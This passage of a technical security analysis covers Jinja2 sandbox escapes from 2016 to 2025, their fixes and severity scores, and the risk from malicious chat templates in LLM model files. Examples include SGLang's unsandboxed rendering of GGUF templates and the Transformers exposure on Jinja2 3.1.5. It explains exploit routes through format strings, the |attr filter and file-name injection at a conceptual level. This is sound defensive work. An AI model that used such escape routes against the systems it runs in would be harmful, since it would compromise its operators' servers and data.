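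The CVE entry for the older flaw has a 2016 number but dates from 8 April 2019, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-10745* (2019). The entry for the newer flaw was created two days earlier, so the second discovery probably prompted somebody to record the first. For more than two years, scanners that relied on CVE entries had no entry for the flaw in Jinja2 2.8.

Some distributions had kept the old version all that time. Rehak's (2019) bug report, *CVE-2016-10745 python-jinja2*, records that Red Hat fixed the 2016 flaw in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 on 7 May 2019. Ubuntu 16.04 followed on 6 June. Debian's development version had moved to Jinja2 2.9.4 in January 2017, but Debian's *CVE-2016-10745* classes the flaw as minor for the stable release. Advice to keep Jinja2 up to date therefore works only if maintainers label security fixes clearly enough for distributors to notice them.

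Vendors also had a reason not to hurry in 2019, since most templates came from a program's own developers. Red Hat noted that its virtualization product used Jinja2 only with "controlled format strings", which an attacker could not exploit, and that another product neither used the sandbox nor accepted untrusted templates. Neither reason would apply to a program that renders chat templates from strangers.

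### From reading values to running code

The maintainers described the danger differently in the release notes for the two fixes. They wrote that the 2.8.1 fix solved problems of "information leakage" and that the 2.10.1 fix was meant to prevent "code execution through untrusted format strings", although format strings had gained no new abilities between the two releases.

An attacker who can read attributes can do more than leak data in two ways. The first is indirect and relies on the secrets the attacker reads. Many web frameworks sign their login cookies with a secret key like the one in Ronacher's example, so an attacker who has read the key can forge a cookie, log in as an administrator, and do whatever the application lets administrators do. A leaked database password or cloud credential can be just as useful.

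Second, reading an attribute can itself run code, as it does with a Python property. Formatting also calls a method of the final object to turn it into text. Python's standard library contains a tool that delays running a module's code until a program first reads one of the module's attributes, although Talin considered it "pathological" for merely reading an attribute to have visible side effects. Such a read can only start code that some object in the process is already set up to run. To run code they choose, attackers need to find an object that loads or executes something they control, and whether they can reach one depends on the program.

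Any template that can reach a secret can therefore leak it, but whether it can also execute code depends on the host program. The tests in the 2019 patch don't resolve this, because they only access the harmless `__class__`.

The severity scores reflect the same uncertainty. The US National Vulnerability Database gave the 2019 flaw 8.6 out of 10, counting a high risk to confidentiality and none to integrity or availability. Oracle's *CVE-2016-10745* (2019) shows the same score and breakdown for the 2016 flaw. Red Hat gave the 2019 flaw 9.0. It rated all three risks as high, as one would expect if attackers could run code. The score would have been 10 if Red Hat had not also rated the attack as harder to carry out.

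In a February 2025 changelog entry, Debian wrote that another flaw in how the sandbox handled `str.format` let a template's author "execute arbitrary Python code".

### A check at the moment of the call

Both fixes put the check in the sandbox's `call` method, so it took effect only when a template called something. The source code of version 2.11.3, which Debian distributes, shows the arrangement. Jinja2 turns `{{ "a{0.__class__}b".format(42) }}` into two nested calls, simplified here:

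```python
environment.call(context, environment.getattr("a{0.__class__}b", "format"), 42)
```

The inner `getattr` returns Python's real, unprotected `format` method. The outer `call` passes it to a function named `inspect_format_method`, which asks three things:

1. Is the object a method?
2. Is its name `format` or `format_map`?
3. Does it belong to a string?

If all three answers are yes, `call` runs the sandbox's own formatter on the string instead of calling the method. Otherwise, the usual rule for calls applies.

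The second check failed in 2019 because its list of names was incomplete. The template also held the real method between the lookup and the call, a weakness that completing the list couldn't fix. If the template stored the method in a variable and called it later, the protection still applied, because that call also went through `call`. But calls made by filters don't go through `call`, so the protection didn't cover them.

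The temporary workaround for people who couldn't upgrade was stricter in this respect. Red Hat recommended overriding `is_safe_attribute` to forbid access to the `format` attribute of strings for the 2016 flaw, and to `format_map` for the 2019 flaw. This prevented all templates, including legitimate ones, from obtaining the methods. A host program that kept both bans would also have blocked the later route through filters.

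The check stayed in `call` through version 3.1.4. A patch by Lydxn (2024), *sandbox indirect calls to str.format*, moved it to the attribute lookup. The maintainers released the change in version 3.1.5 on 21 December 2024, about eight years after the first fix.

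## The escapes fixed in December 2024 and March 2025

Jinja2's maintainers fixed three more escapes within eleven weeks. Version 3.1.5 fixed the escape through filters and a compiler flaw unrelated to the `format` method. Version 3.1.6, released on 5 March 2025, fixed an escape through the built-in `|attr` filter. Judging by the code, version 3.1.5 had introduced the simplest form of that escape.

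### A filter that calls what the template supplies

Up to version 3.1.4, the sandbox checked for `format` only in `call`, which calls made by filters bypass. Suppose that a host program registers this filter so that templates can apply its helper functions to a value:

```python
def apply(value, function):
    return function(value)
```

If a template applies the filter to the number 42 and passes a string's `format` method as the function, Jinja2 generates roughly this code:

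```python
apply(42, environment.getattr("a{0.__class__}b", "format"))
```

In 3.1.4, `environment.getattr` returns the real `format` method, which `apply` then calls. The line contains no `environment.call`, so Python's own formatting code reads `__class__` and the result is `a<class 'int'>b`. In 3.1.5, the same template gives `ab`.

According to OSV's entry for this flaw, *CVE-2024-56326* (2024), exploiting it requires an attacker who controls the template's content and a host program with a filter that calls the stored method. None of Jinja2's built-in filters does this, but a custom filter might.

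Custom filters that never call their input directly can also qualify. The test that came with the fix uses a filter that calls a method named `run` on its input, as a developer might do if they expected the input to be one of the program's own objects. The template stores a string's `format` method under the name `run` in a namespace object, then passes that object to the filter. Because a template's author can choose the names of a namespace's attributes, the namespace can imitate almost any object whose methods a filter calls. The filter must pass at least one argument to the method, because a field in a format string needs a value to start from.

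The test also shows that an attacker needs no data from the host program, because its format string starts from a variable that the program never supplied. Jinja2's placeholder for missing variables is written in Python, and special attributes lead from it to Python's built-in functions. The field in the test reaches the function that imports modules. In 2016, Ronacher had thought programs "somewhat safe" if they passed only objects implemented in C to a format string. A Jinja2 program can't rely on that, because any template can name a missing variable. Keeping the render context small limits the secrets within easy reach, but it doesn't block this path.

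The test only tries to read the import function, which a format string can't call. OSV nevertheless lists the impact as arbitrary Python code execution. The patch doesn't include the steps between reading the function and executing code, so it is more direct evidence of what a template could read than of code execution.

### The move from the call to the lookup

Lydxn wrote the fix in September 2024, three months before the release. The fix deletes the check in `call` and makes `getattr` and `getitem` return a protected function instead of the real method, so a template can't pass the real method to a filter.

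`getitem` also needed the change, because `"text"['format']` finds the same method as `"text".format`. The built-in `map` filter, which can collect an attribute from every object in a list, uses `getitem` too, so the patch protected `map` without changing the filter's own code.

The protected function keeps a reference to the real method because Lydxn used Python's standard `update_wrapper` function, which copies the method's name and documentation to the new function and stores the original method in its `__wrapped__` attribute. A template can't read that attribute because its name starts with an underscore, so the fix for format strings depends on the same rule that format strings had allowed templates to bypass.

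Moving the check also lets a template call an uninspected formatting method if a filter looks up the method without going through the environment and returns it. The old check would have caught this because it inspected every method that a template called, wherever the method came from. The new one covers only formatting methods that the template gets through the environment, whatever code calls them. Keeping both checks would have closed this gap, but the patch removed the old one.

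### Two names missing from the immutable environment

Version 3.1.5 also corrected `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`. The older `sandbox.py`, as copied in config-ninja, forbids the list methods `append`, `extend`, `insert`, `remove`, `reverse` and `sort`, but not `clear` or `pop`. A template could therefore empty the host program's list of messages or remove the last one.

Python 2 lists had no `clear` method, which may explain why it was omitted, but they did have `pop`. The same file already blocked both methods for sets and dictionaries. Jinja's changelog lists the correction as an ordinary change, with an issue number and no security advisory. That seems reasonable, since the methods only damage data the template can already see.

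### A file name that runs as code

The compiler flaw, CVE-2024-56201, concerns an error message. A template can import a macro, which is a reusable piece of template code, from another template with a statement such as `{% from "macros.html" import button %}`. If `macros.html` contains no `button`, Jinja2 produces a message that names the template with the faulty import. The compiler writes this message into the generated Python in advance, as an f-string. For a template called `page.html`, the message looks roughly like this:

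```python
f"the template {included_template.__name__!r} (imported on line 1 in 'page.html') does not export the requested name 'button'"
```

An f-string is a Python string with expressions in braces, which Python evaluates when it reaches the string. Unlike the fields of a `format` string, these expressions can include function calls. Before version 3.1.5, Jinja2's compiler copied the template's name into the f-string unchanged, so Python treated text in braces in the name as an expression.

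The sandbox can't stop this because it only checks what template expressions do, and the file name becomes part of the Python code around those expressions without a call to `environment.getattr` or `environment.call`. Of the five escapes, only this one leads directly to arbitrary code execution, with no intermediate step from reading an attribute to running code.

The flaw can be exploited with or without the sandbox, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1472* (2026). It matters most for programs that use the sandbox, because without it a template's author can usually run code through special attributes anyway.

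An attacker needs to control both the file name and the content. The name must contain the code, and the content must import something that doesn't exist, because the generated program builds the message only in that case. A website that lets users upload templates under names they choose would meet both conditions. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-56201* recommends restricting users to predefined names. When a host program compiles a template from a string, as it can with a chat template from a model's metadata, the template has no name unless the program supplies one.

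*fix f-string syntax error in code generation* (Spieckermann, 2023) doubles every brace in the template's name so that Python's f-strings treat it as a literal brace. Its test creates a template named `{bad}` that imports a missing macro. Without the fix, Python looks for a variable called `bad` and raises a `NameError` instead of Jinja2's usual error for an undefined value.

The flaw had been public for almost two years before the release. In January 2023, Rafal Krupinski reported it as an ordinary bug in the GitHub issue *f-string sytax error when importing macro in a template*. Krupinski's project had a file whose name was a template, `{% jinja expr %}.jinja`, and importing a macro into it failed because Python couldn't parse the text between the braces. The shorter form `import ... as` didn't cause the error. In retrospect, the error revealed the flaw, because Python can only find a syntax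 error in a file name if it is parsing the name as code.

Spieckermann's fix dates from May 2023. Its pull request, GitHub's *fix f-string syntax error in code generation*, also describes a syntax error. The first version joined separate strings with `+` to keep the name out of the f-string. The maintainers released the brace-doubling version 19 months later, with a security advisory. Ubuntu's *USN-7343-2* (2025) credits Krupinski with discovering the vulnerability.

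The bug was a side effect of Jinja2's switch to f-strings. These require Python 3.6, so Jinja2 couldn't use them until version 3.0 dropped support for Python 2.7 and 3.5. Debian's *CVE-2024-56201* traces the bug to version 3.0.0 and lists 2.11.3 as unaffected.

### The |attr filter's own lookup

`"text"|attr("format")` does almost the same as `"text".format`, but `|attr` never falls back to items.

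To get this behaviour, the filter had its own lookup code. Lord (2025), in *attr filter uses env.getattr*, removed it, and the deleted lines show what it did in version 3.1.5:

1. It converted the name to a string and read the attribute with Python's own `getattr`.
2. If the environment was sandboxed, it passed the name to `is_safe_attribute`.
3. If the result was true, it returned the value unchanged.

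The filter therefore blocked `__class__`, just as ordinary attribute access does. But `is_safe_attribute` allows `format`, because the sandbox protects that method in a separate step in the environment's `getattr`, which the filter didn't use. The template received the real `format` method and could call it directly. The environment's `call` no longer checked for formatting methods, so Python's unchecked formatting code ran.

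To exploit CVE-2025-27516, an attacker needed only to control the template's content. The `|attr` filter is built in, so the host program didn't have to register anything, and the template didn't need any data. The test in Lord's patch uses the same format string and kind of missing variable as the December test, but with `|attr` in place of the custom filter.

Lord made the filter call `environment.getattr`, so it now gets the protected function and applies any stricter rules the host program has added. The filter now checks that the attribute exists before making this call, to avoid the fallback to items. It first searches with a Python function that doesn't run properties, and if that finds nothing, it checks for attributes the object creates on request.

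### Whether version 3.1.5 opened the direct route

OSV's *CVE-2025-27516* (2025) lists every version before 3.1.6 as affected. The code suggests that the direct route, in which the template fetches `format` with `|attr` and calls it, didn't work in 3.1.4. Comparing the three versions gives these results:

| How the template gets the method and who calls it | 3.1.4 | 3.1.5 | 3.1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
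| Dot or brackets, called by the template | Protected in `call` | Protected at lookup | Protected at lookup |
| Dot or brackets, called by a custom filter | Open | Protected at lookup | Protected at lookup |
| `attr` filter, called by the template | Protected in `call` | Open | Protected at lookup |
| `attr` filter, called by a custom filter | Open | Open | Protected at lookup |

The evidence for the third row is mostly direct. Lydxn's patch shows the lines it removed from 3.1.4. In config-ninja's copy of the old file, `call` inspects any method it receives, including one from a filter. The copy on Searchfox, Mozilla's site for browsing source code, includes the December changes and no longer has that inspection. The lines Lord deleted show how `|attr` worked in 3.1.5.

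`|attr` probably worked the same way in 3.1.4, because Lydxn's patch changed only the sandbox file and its tests, and the 3.1.5 changelog mentions changes to `|unique` and `|int` but not to `|attr`. Balhar (2025), in *CVE-2025-27516*, adapted Lord's fix to version 2.10.1 from 2019 and had to change `|attr` there too. So 3.1.4 would probably have passed the March test.

Upgrading from 3.1.4 to 3.1.5 therefore exposed programs with no risky custom filters to a new format-string flaw, while fixing one that couldn't affect them. The new exposure lasted 74 days. The upgrade was still worthwhile for programs that had risky custom filters or let users choose file names.

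The advisory's wider range is partly justified, because the combination in the last row was open in 3.1.4 and earlier. But that combination needs a custom filter, and a template could have used the same filter without `|attr`. Backports are a better reason to treat old versions as affected. Linux distributions often apply security patches to an old version without changing its number, so the number alone isn't enough to tell whether a packaged copy is safe. For example, a distributor that added the December fix to version 2.11.3 would have opened the direct route there as well.

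Distributors disagreed about the urgency. Red Hat rated the `|attr` flaw as important, while Debian classed it in *CVE-2025-27516* as a minor issue for its stable release. That release was still vulnerable in May 2025 and was fixed later. Some updates also caused new problems. Ubuntu's March update prevented Jinja2 from being imported on Ubuntu 18.04 and 20.04 until a second update on 12 March. Two of the three security updates listed in Debian's *Information on source package jinja2* needed a follow-up to repair something they had broken.

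### Why the scores range from 5.4 to 8.8

The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts answers to a fixed set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. GitHub, where Jinja2's maintainers publish their advisories, used version 4.0 and scored all three flaws 5.4, or "medium". Other organisations used version 3.1 and mostly rated them "high", which starts at 7.0.

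MITRE's *Jinja has a sandbox breakout through indirect reference to format method* (2024), the official CVE record for the filter flaw, lists severity scores of 5.4 from GitHub and 7.8 from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-56326* gives the same flaw 6.3. For the `|attr` flaw, Red Hat's *CVE-2025-27516* gives 7.3 and lists a score of 8.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The compiler flaw also has scores of 7.3 from Red Hat and 8.8 from the NVD.

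All the scorers agreed that a successful attack does high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. They differed on how hard the attack is and how far the damage reaches:

| Scorer and flaw | Attack vector | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction | Scope | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat, filter flaw | Local | High | High | Required | Unchanged | 6.3 |
| CISA, filter flaw | Local | Low | Low | None | Unchanged | 7.8 |
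| Red Hat, compiler and `attr` flaws | Local | Low | Low | Required | Unchanged | 7.3 |
| NVD, compiler and `attr` flaws | Local | Low | Low | None | Changed | 8.8 |
| OSV's entry, compiler flaw | Network | Low | Low | None | Unchanged | 8.8 |

Version 3.1 has a published formula. With high damage in all three categories and an unchanged scope, it adds two numbers and rounds the sum up to one decimal place:

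impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.873

exploitability = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V is 0.55 for a local attack and 0.85 for one over a network. C is 0.77 for low complexity and 0.44 for high. P is 0.62 if the attacker needs low privileges and 0.27 if high. U is 0.85 if no other person has to do anything and 0.62 if somebody does. CISA's answers give

8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.835

and 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708, which rounds up to 7.8. If user interaction is required, the exploitability falls to 1.338 and the score to 7.3. Changing the attack vector to network instead raises the exploitability to 2.835 and the score to 8.8.

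The NVD reached 8.8 in a different way. It kept the attack local but answered that the scope changes, meaning that a flaw in one component gives the attacker power over something outside that component's authority. The formula then uses a P of 0.68 and a different impact term, and multiplies the sum by 1.08:

1.08 × (6.048 + 2.012) = 8.705

which also rounds up to 8.8. The usual example of a changed scope is a program that breaks out of a virtual machine and attacks the computer underneath. By choosing it here, the NVD treated Jinja2's sandbox as a real security boundary. Red Hat and CISA scored the flaws as if the template and the host program belonged to the same domain, which fits the fact that they share a process.

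Version 4.0 instead sorts combinations of answers into groups that experts have ranked by severity and derives the score from the group. It also adds a question about attack requirements, meaning conditions in the target that the attacker doesn't control, such as a suitable custom filter. GitHub answered that such requirements are present and that the attack needs passive interaction, such as someone rendering the template through normal use of the application.

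The disagreement over interaction accounts for only 0.5 of the 2.4-point gap, because CISA's score would have dropped from 7.8 to 7.3 if it had answered "required". The other 1.9 points come from the question about requirements and the different scale.

GitHub gave identical answers for all three flaws, so its score doesn't distinguish between the flaw that needs a custom filter, the one that needs a chosen file name and the one that needs only a template. Its answer about requirements is hard to justify for the `|attr` flaw, which exposed every sandboxed program on 3.1.5 that rendered an attacker's template. Red Hat's scores separate the flaws better. It rated the custom-filter flaw moderate because attacks would work "only in specific applications".

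None of these scores is based on a chat template from a stranger. With such a template, the attacker needs no privileges, because anyone can publish a model, but a user has to load it. Version 3.1 sets P at 0.85 when no privileges are needed and U at 0.62 when a user has to act. CISA used the same two values the other way round, so the score is again 7.8. An organisation that patches only flaws rated "high" would act on a 7.8 but might ignore GitHub's 5.4.

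CISA also noted no known exploitation of any of the three flaws, according to MITRE's records for the filter flaw, *CVE-2024-56201* and *CVE-2025-27516*. It assessed the December flaws within a week of the release, so that assessment provides little evidence about later attacks.

### After version 3.1.6

In June 2026, Jinja's changelog showed no release after 3.1.6, and in July Debian's *CVE-2025-27516* still listed that version for its development branch. Sixteen months without another escape fix is not unusual for Jinja2. More than two years passed between the fixes of 2016 and 2019, and more than five between the fixes of 2019 and 2024.

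The Python community's advisory database published entries for all three flaws on 7 July 2026, so their 2026 numbers make the flaws look newer than they are. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1471* (2026) covers the `|attr` flaw, PYSEC-2026-1472 the compiler flaw, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1475* (2026) the filter flaw. A scanner that reports one of these numbers has found an old copy of Jinja2, or possibly a patched copy that kept its old version number.

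### The five escapes

The table leaves out two other vulnerabilities fixed in 2024, in versions 3.1.3 and 3.1.4, because they affect the HTML that the `|xmlattr` filter produces and don't let a template escape the sandbox.

| Escape | Route | Missed check | What the attacker needs | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2016-10745 | A format string reads special attributes | Python's formatter ignored the sandbox's rules | Control of the template | 2.8.1, December 2016: the sandbox uses its own formatter when a template calls `format` |
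| CVE-2019-10906 | The same, through `format_map` | `call` recognized only the name `format` | Control of the template, and Python 3 | 2.10.1, April 2019: `call` also recognizes `format_map` |
| CVE-2024-56326 | A custom filter calls a stored `format` method | Calls inside filters don't go through `call` | Control of the template, and a suitable custom filter | 3.1.5, December 2024: the check moves to the attribute lookup |
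| CVE-2024-56201 | Python runs code in the template's file name | The compiler didn't escape braces in the name | Control of the template and its file name, in 3.0.0 to 3.1.4 | 3.1.5, December 2024: the compiler doubles the braces |
| CVE-2025-27516 | The `attr` filter returns the real `format` method | The filter had its own lookup, without the protection for formatting methods | Control of the template (before 3.1.5, also a suitable custom filter) | 3.1.6, March 2025: the filter uses the environment's lookup |

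## The case for relying on the sandbox, and the conditions it needs

The five escapes show that the sandbox has had serious flaws, but an attacker can use a flaw only if the host program allows it, and chat templates have much less to work with than most web templates. Supporters of the sandbox argue that a program can render chat templates safely if it meets a few conditions. They can also point out that the best-known attacks through model files worked because the programs had no sandbox.

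### The maintainers' advice

Jinja's official page on the sandbox begins with a statement that the sandbox "can be used to render untrusted templates". A comment at the top of the source file, which Searchfox reproduces, goes further and describes a layer that "ensures unsafe operations cannot be performed". In April 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, advised an inference server's developers to switch to `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment` because this "will prevent the execution of arbitrary Python code on the server".

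Jinja2's maintainers are more cautious than that. Their page adds that the sandbox alone "is not a solution for perfect security", and it leaves several jobs to the host program:

- The program should catch errors, because a template can fail both when Jinja2 compiles it and when it renders.
- It should run with limits on processor time and memory, since a small template can produce a huge output.
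- It may have to process the output further. Jinja2 only produces text and doesn't understand JavaScript, for example, so it can't tell what the text will do in a browser.
- It should pass only the data that the template needs. The maintainers warn against global data and against objects whose methods have side effects.

The list doesn't mention updates, although the escapes make them at least as important as anything on it.

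Even with these conditions, the sandbox makes an attack much harder. It blocks the well-known routes through special attributes, so the attacker needs a new flaw, a victim who hasn't installed the fix for an old one, or a host program that exposes something dangerous to templates.

The sandbox is also easy to adopt. A developer usually has to change one line, and ordinary chat templates keep working because they don't need attributes that start with an underscore.

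### What Transformers gives a template

Hugging Face's Transformers library is the most important test of this view, since it introduced chat templates and many other programs render them through it. It uses `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, the stricter of the two classes, and adds the following:

| Addition | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `raise_exception` | Function | Stops the rendering with an error message that the template supplies |
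| `strftime_now` | Function | Returns the current date and time in a format that the template supplies |
| `tojson` | Filter | Converts a value to JSON, a text format for data, without escaping HTML characters as Jinja2's own version does |
| `break` and `continue` | Extension | End a loop early or skip to its next round |
| `generation` | Extension | Marks the assistant's part of the text so that training code can find it |

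Jinja2's built-in functions and filters, such as `range` and `|trim`, remain available too.

The template also receives data: the messages, any tools and documents, the option that opens an assistant turn, and the text of special tokens such as the one that ends a sequence. These are normally strings, true-or-false values, lists and dictionaries.

When a programmer gives Transformers a Python function as a tool, the library builds a dictionary from the function's name, documentation and type hints, and passes the template that dictionary instead of the function. If the function sends e-mails, the template can print its description but can't call it.

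A template that stays within the sandbox can therefore work on text, look up the date and raise errors. Nothing that Transformers adds opens a file, connects to a network or queries a database. Web applications often give their templates functions that do, to fetch the data for an invoice or a report. A chat template only has to format a conversation that the program already has.

This greatly reduces what a template can do by calling functions, but does less to limit which attributes it could reach if the checks failed. `raise_exception` and `strftime_now` are written in Python, so only the underscore rule keeps templates away from their global variables. Removing both functions wouldn't solve this, since the test for the December 2024 fix started from an undefined variable.

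### Testing the five escapes

Transformers refuses to render a chat template with a Jinja2 version older than 3.1.0. Rocketknight1 (2024), in *Update chat template docs and bump Jinja version*, raised the minimum in June 2024, six months before the first of the three recent fixes. Transformers therefore rules out the escapes of 2016 and 2019, but it accepts versions with the later flaws. The table compares what each escape needs with what Transformers provides:

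| Escape | What it needs | Result in Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2016-10745 (`format`) | Jinja2 before 2.8.1 | Fails: version too old |
| CVE-2019-10906 (`format_map`) | Jinja2 before 2.10.1 | Fails: version too old |
| CVE-2024-56326 (custom filter) | Jinja2 up to 3.1.4, and a filter that calls what the template supplies | Fails: no such filter |
| CVE-2024-56201 (file name) | Jinja2 3.0.0 to 3.1.4, and a file name that the attacker controls | Fails: the template has no file name |
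| CVE-2025-27516 (`attr` filter) | Jinja2 3.1.5, and control of the template | Works |

The custom-filter escape fails because `tojson` passes its input to Python's standard JSON function, which converts dictionaries, lists, strings, numbers and a few constants, and raises an error for most other objects. The December test hid a `format` method in a namespace object, and `tojson` would reject that object without calling anything on it.

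An added function could cause the same problem as a filter if it called its argument, but neither of Transformers' two functions does. One puts the argument into an exception, and the other passes it to Python's date formatting. The `generation` extension does call a function, but Jinja2 compiles that function from the text between the extension's tags, so the usual checks apply inside it.

The file-name escape fails because Transformers compiles the template from a string and gives it no name. The environment also lacks a loader, the component that finds other templates, so a chat template can't import them by name.

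The last escape needs nothing from the host program, so a published chat template could have used it against any Transformers installation with Jinja2 3.1.5. These results come from comparing the code, not from running attacks.

Only one of the official Jinja2 releases that Transformers accepts lets a known escape through. This supports the argument that a small render context helps, because a program with a careless filter would have been vulnerable with every release from 3.1.0 to 3.1.5. But the advice to update has a weakness, since Transformers users who installed 3.1.5 promptly were more exposed than those who stayed on 3.1.4.

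Transformers could rule out this escape by raising its minimum Jinja2 version to 3.1.6. That would also exclude the older releases in which a chat template could delete messages with `pop` or `clear`.

### What an attacker would gain on version 3.1.5

A successful `|attr` attack on Transformers would first let the template read values and insert them into its output. In a web application, the attacker often sees that output immediately. But a chat template's output goes to the model, and whoever wrote the template may have published it months earlier and have no connection to the computer where it runs.

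To learn a secret this way, the attacker needs some means of receiving it. On a public chat server, they could ask the model to repeat the start of its prompt, using the service as any other customer would. If the model runs on a private laptop, they would need something else that sends text out, such as a tool that opens web pages.

An attacker who could execute code would avoid this difficulty, but as with the earlier format-string flaws, whether they can depends on which objects the template can reach. A process that runs a language model has usually loaded several large libraries, which gives an attacker many objects to search. It would be unwise to assume that none of them allows code execution.

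### The conditions that Transformers leaves to others

Transformers meets the condition about data only as long as the application adds no data of its own. According to Hugging Face's *Expanding Chat Templates with Tools and Documents*, developers can pass any extra argument to `apply_chat_template` for the template to use. The page sets no restrictions on these arguments, which can be strings, lists, dictionaries "or whatever else you want".

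Suppose an application passes a `user` object so that a template can include the user's name. If the object also has a `delete` method, an attacker's template can call `user.delete()`, even in the immutable environment. The attacker would have to know or guess the variable's name, but anyone can look it up in an open-source application. Passing only the user's name, as a string, would avoid the problem.

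A developer may not realise that this choice affects security. Hugging Face's main guide to chat templates doesn't mention the sandbox or the conditions that Jinja2's maintainers attach to it.

The library also leaves error handling and resource limits to the application. A template can call `raise_exception` to reject a conversation it can't format, such as one with messages in the wrong order, and the calling program must handle the exception. Transformers doesn't limit the time or memory a template uses. The same guide recommends applying the template to a whole dataset before training, so these limits matter on training machines as well as chat servers.

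Finally, the sandbox protects only the rendering. A model repository can contain several named chat templates, and Transformers used these names as file names when it saved a tokenizer. Rapid7 describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-9856, in versions up to 5.8.0.dev0. An attacker could choose a name that pointed outside the folder the user had selected, so that saving the tokenizer wrote the attacker's text elsewhere on the disk, even if the template never ran. Jinja2's compiler flaw involved a similar oversight, since in both cases the developers had protected the program against a template's content but not its name.

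### Renderers without a sandbox

Some programs that render chat templates have not used the sandbox at all. The inference server SGLang is the most recent confirmed case. Its flaw, CVE-2026-5760, was in the code for reranking, in which a model sorts documents by how relevant they are to a query. CERT/CC's note, which credits Stuart Beck with the report, describes the attack as follows:

1. The attacker publishes a GGUF file with a malicious chat template. The template includes a phrase that makes SGLang use the vulnerable code.
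2. The operator of a server downloads the file and loads the model.
3. Somebody sends a request to the server's reranking address.
4. SGLang renders the template in Jinja2's ordinary `Environment`, and the attacker's code runs with the server's permissions.

Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* gives the severity as 9.8 out of 10 and describes a published exploit. The exploit starts by reading a special attribute of a function that Jinja2 provides to every template, so SGLang's developers couldn't have prevented the attack by passing less data to the template. The sandbox would have blocked that first step on any version of Jinja2 that Transformers accepts.

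CERT/CC received no answer from SGLang's maintainers and published its note on 20 April 2026 without a patch. According to Wiz, the project accepted a fix nine days later and included it in version 0.5.11. The fix replaced `Environment` with `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, as CERT/CC had recommended.

The mistake was already well known. Miggo describes it in LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a single interface to many language models. A LiteLLM function rendered the template from a model's `tokenizer_config.json` in an ordinary environment until version 1.34.42 switched to the sandboxed class. llama-cpp-python had the same kind of flaw in 2024. The Hacker News (2026) compares that flaw with SGLang's and cites vLLM's 2025 flaw as another example of the same attack surface, although the only recorded harm in vLLM was denial of service.

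Such mistakes are easy to miss because the ordinary environment renders every legitimate chat template correctly, so the usual tests pass. The risk arises whenever developers write their own rendering code instead of calling Transformers. vLLM, for example, has its own version of the `generation` extension. That isn't a flaw, but developers who maintain separate template code have to remember to choose the sandboxed environment.

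### The sandbox as a detector

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, uses the sandbox to look for malicious templates. Its example test takes the chat template from a GGUF file, renders it in a `SandboxedEnvironment` without any data, and reports a problem if Jinja2 raises a `SecurityError`. It reports nothing for any other error.

This test should catch a simple copy of the SGLang exploit, but it would miss many other exploits because a real chat template often fails before its last line if there is no conversation to format. For example, a template that begins by reading the role of the first message stops there with an ordinary error. The test then returns the same result as for a harmless template, even if the next line contains an attack.

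A template that uses `break` fails even earlier, since the test's environment doesn't include the extension for it. An attacker could also make the harmful line run only when a message has certain content. Supplying a realistic conversation and the same additions as Transformers would improve the test, but a successful escape might still raise no `SecurityError`, because it is designed to avoid the check that raises one. A `SecurityError` is therefore a useful warning, but its absence is no reason to render the template without a sandbox.

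### Frappe and the functions it supplied

Frappe is a Python web framework, and ERPNext is a business-management system built on it. Both let some users write Jinja2 templates, such as those for letters to customers. Recent flaws in Frappe and ERPNext show how a host program can have a working sandbox and still lose most of its benefit.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66434* (2025) concerns the text of payment reminders in ERPNext up to version 15.89.0. Frappe rendered the text in its own version of `SandboxedEnvironment`, but a function called `get_safe_globals()` gave templates dangerous tools, including `frappe.db.sql`, which runs database queries. A user who could edit the reminder's text could therefore query the database without accessing a forbidden attribute.

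CryptoCat's *Guest Stored XSS and Safe-Jinja File Write to RCE in Frappe* describes a 2026 case in which the attacker needs no account to begin. The attacker first stores a script in the name field of an OAuth client, an entry that registers an outside application to use Frappe's login system. When a user with enough privileges views that name in a browser, the script runs with that user's permissions. It can then use a template to write a file on the server, which leads to code execution.

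The template could write the file because Frappe had exposed a file-writing function in its supposedly safe template mode. The fix CryptoCat describes confined Frappe's file writer and didn't require a change to Jinja2.

Two advisories from August 2026 describe related mistakes. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65974* (2026), which has a severity score of 9.9, reports that Frappe let restricted code call `frappe.render_template` without limiting what the new template could use, so a user with few permissions could run code on the server. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72911* (2026) reports that the subject, text and PDF name of ERPNext's account statements could contain template expressions with unrestricted access to `frappe.utils`, a collection of helper functions.

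VulnCheck's *Frappe Framework Development Branch Incorrect Authorization via Jinja Template Preview Endpoint* reports another such flaw in development builds of Frappe. Anyone with permission to print a document could submit their own template and use it to query the database and read other users' password hashes, the scrambled form in which a system stores passwords.

These repeated flaws suggest that "pass only the data that is relevant" is hard advice to follow in a large application. Every new feature is a reason to give templates another function, and templates can reach other functions through it. The advice is much easier for Transformers to follow, because a chat template needs access to so little.

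### Which failures count against the sandbox

SGLang, LiteLLM and llama-cpp-python rendered templates without the sandbox, so their flaws are not evidence that it fails. SGLang's flaw is evidence in the sandbox's favour, because the published exploit depends on an attribute that the sandbox blocks. Jinja2's design is still partly to blame, because the default environment is unsafe and developers have to know about the sandboxed one to use it.

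Frappe's flaws don't count against the sandbox's attribute checks either. The templates used functions that Frappe's developers had supplied, against the maintainers' advice. An allowlist for calls would not have prevented this, because `get_safe_globals()` was already meant to be a list of safe things, and the developers had put the database function on it. No rule inside Jinja2 can determine whether a function that the host program deliberately provides is too powerful.

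Escapes in old versions still count against the sandbox, because its own checks or Jinja2's compiler failed. Once a fix is available, people who don't install it share some of the responsibility, as do developers of libraries that still accept the vulnerable release. Until then, a host program can do everything on the Jinja2 maintainers' list and still be exposed. Transformers users on Jinja2 3.1.5 were exposed in this way until 5 March 2025, even if they passed only messages, caught every error and limited the server's resources.

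## The case that a filter inside Python cannot be made reliable

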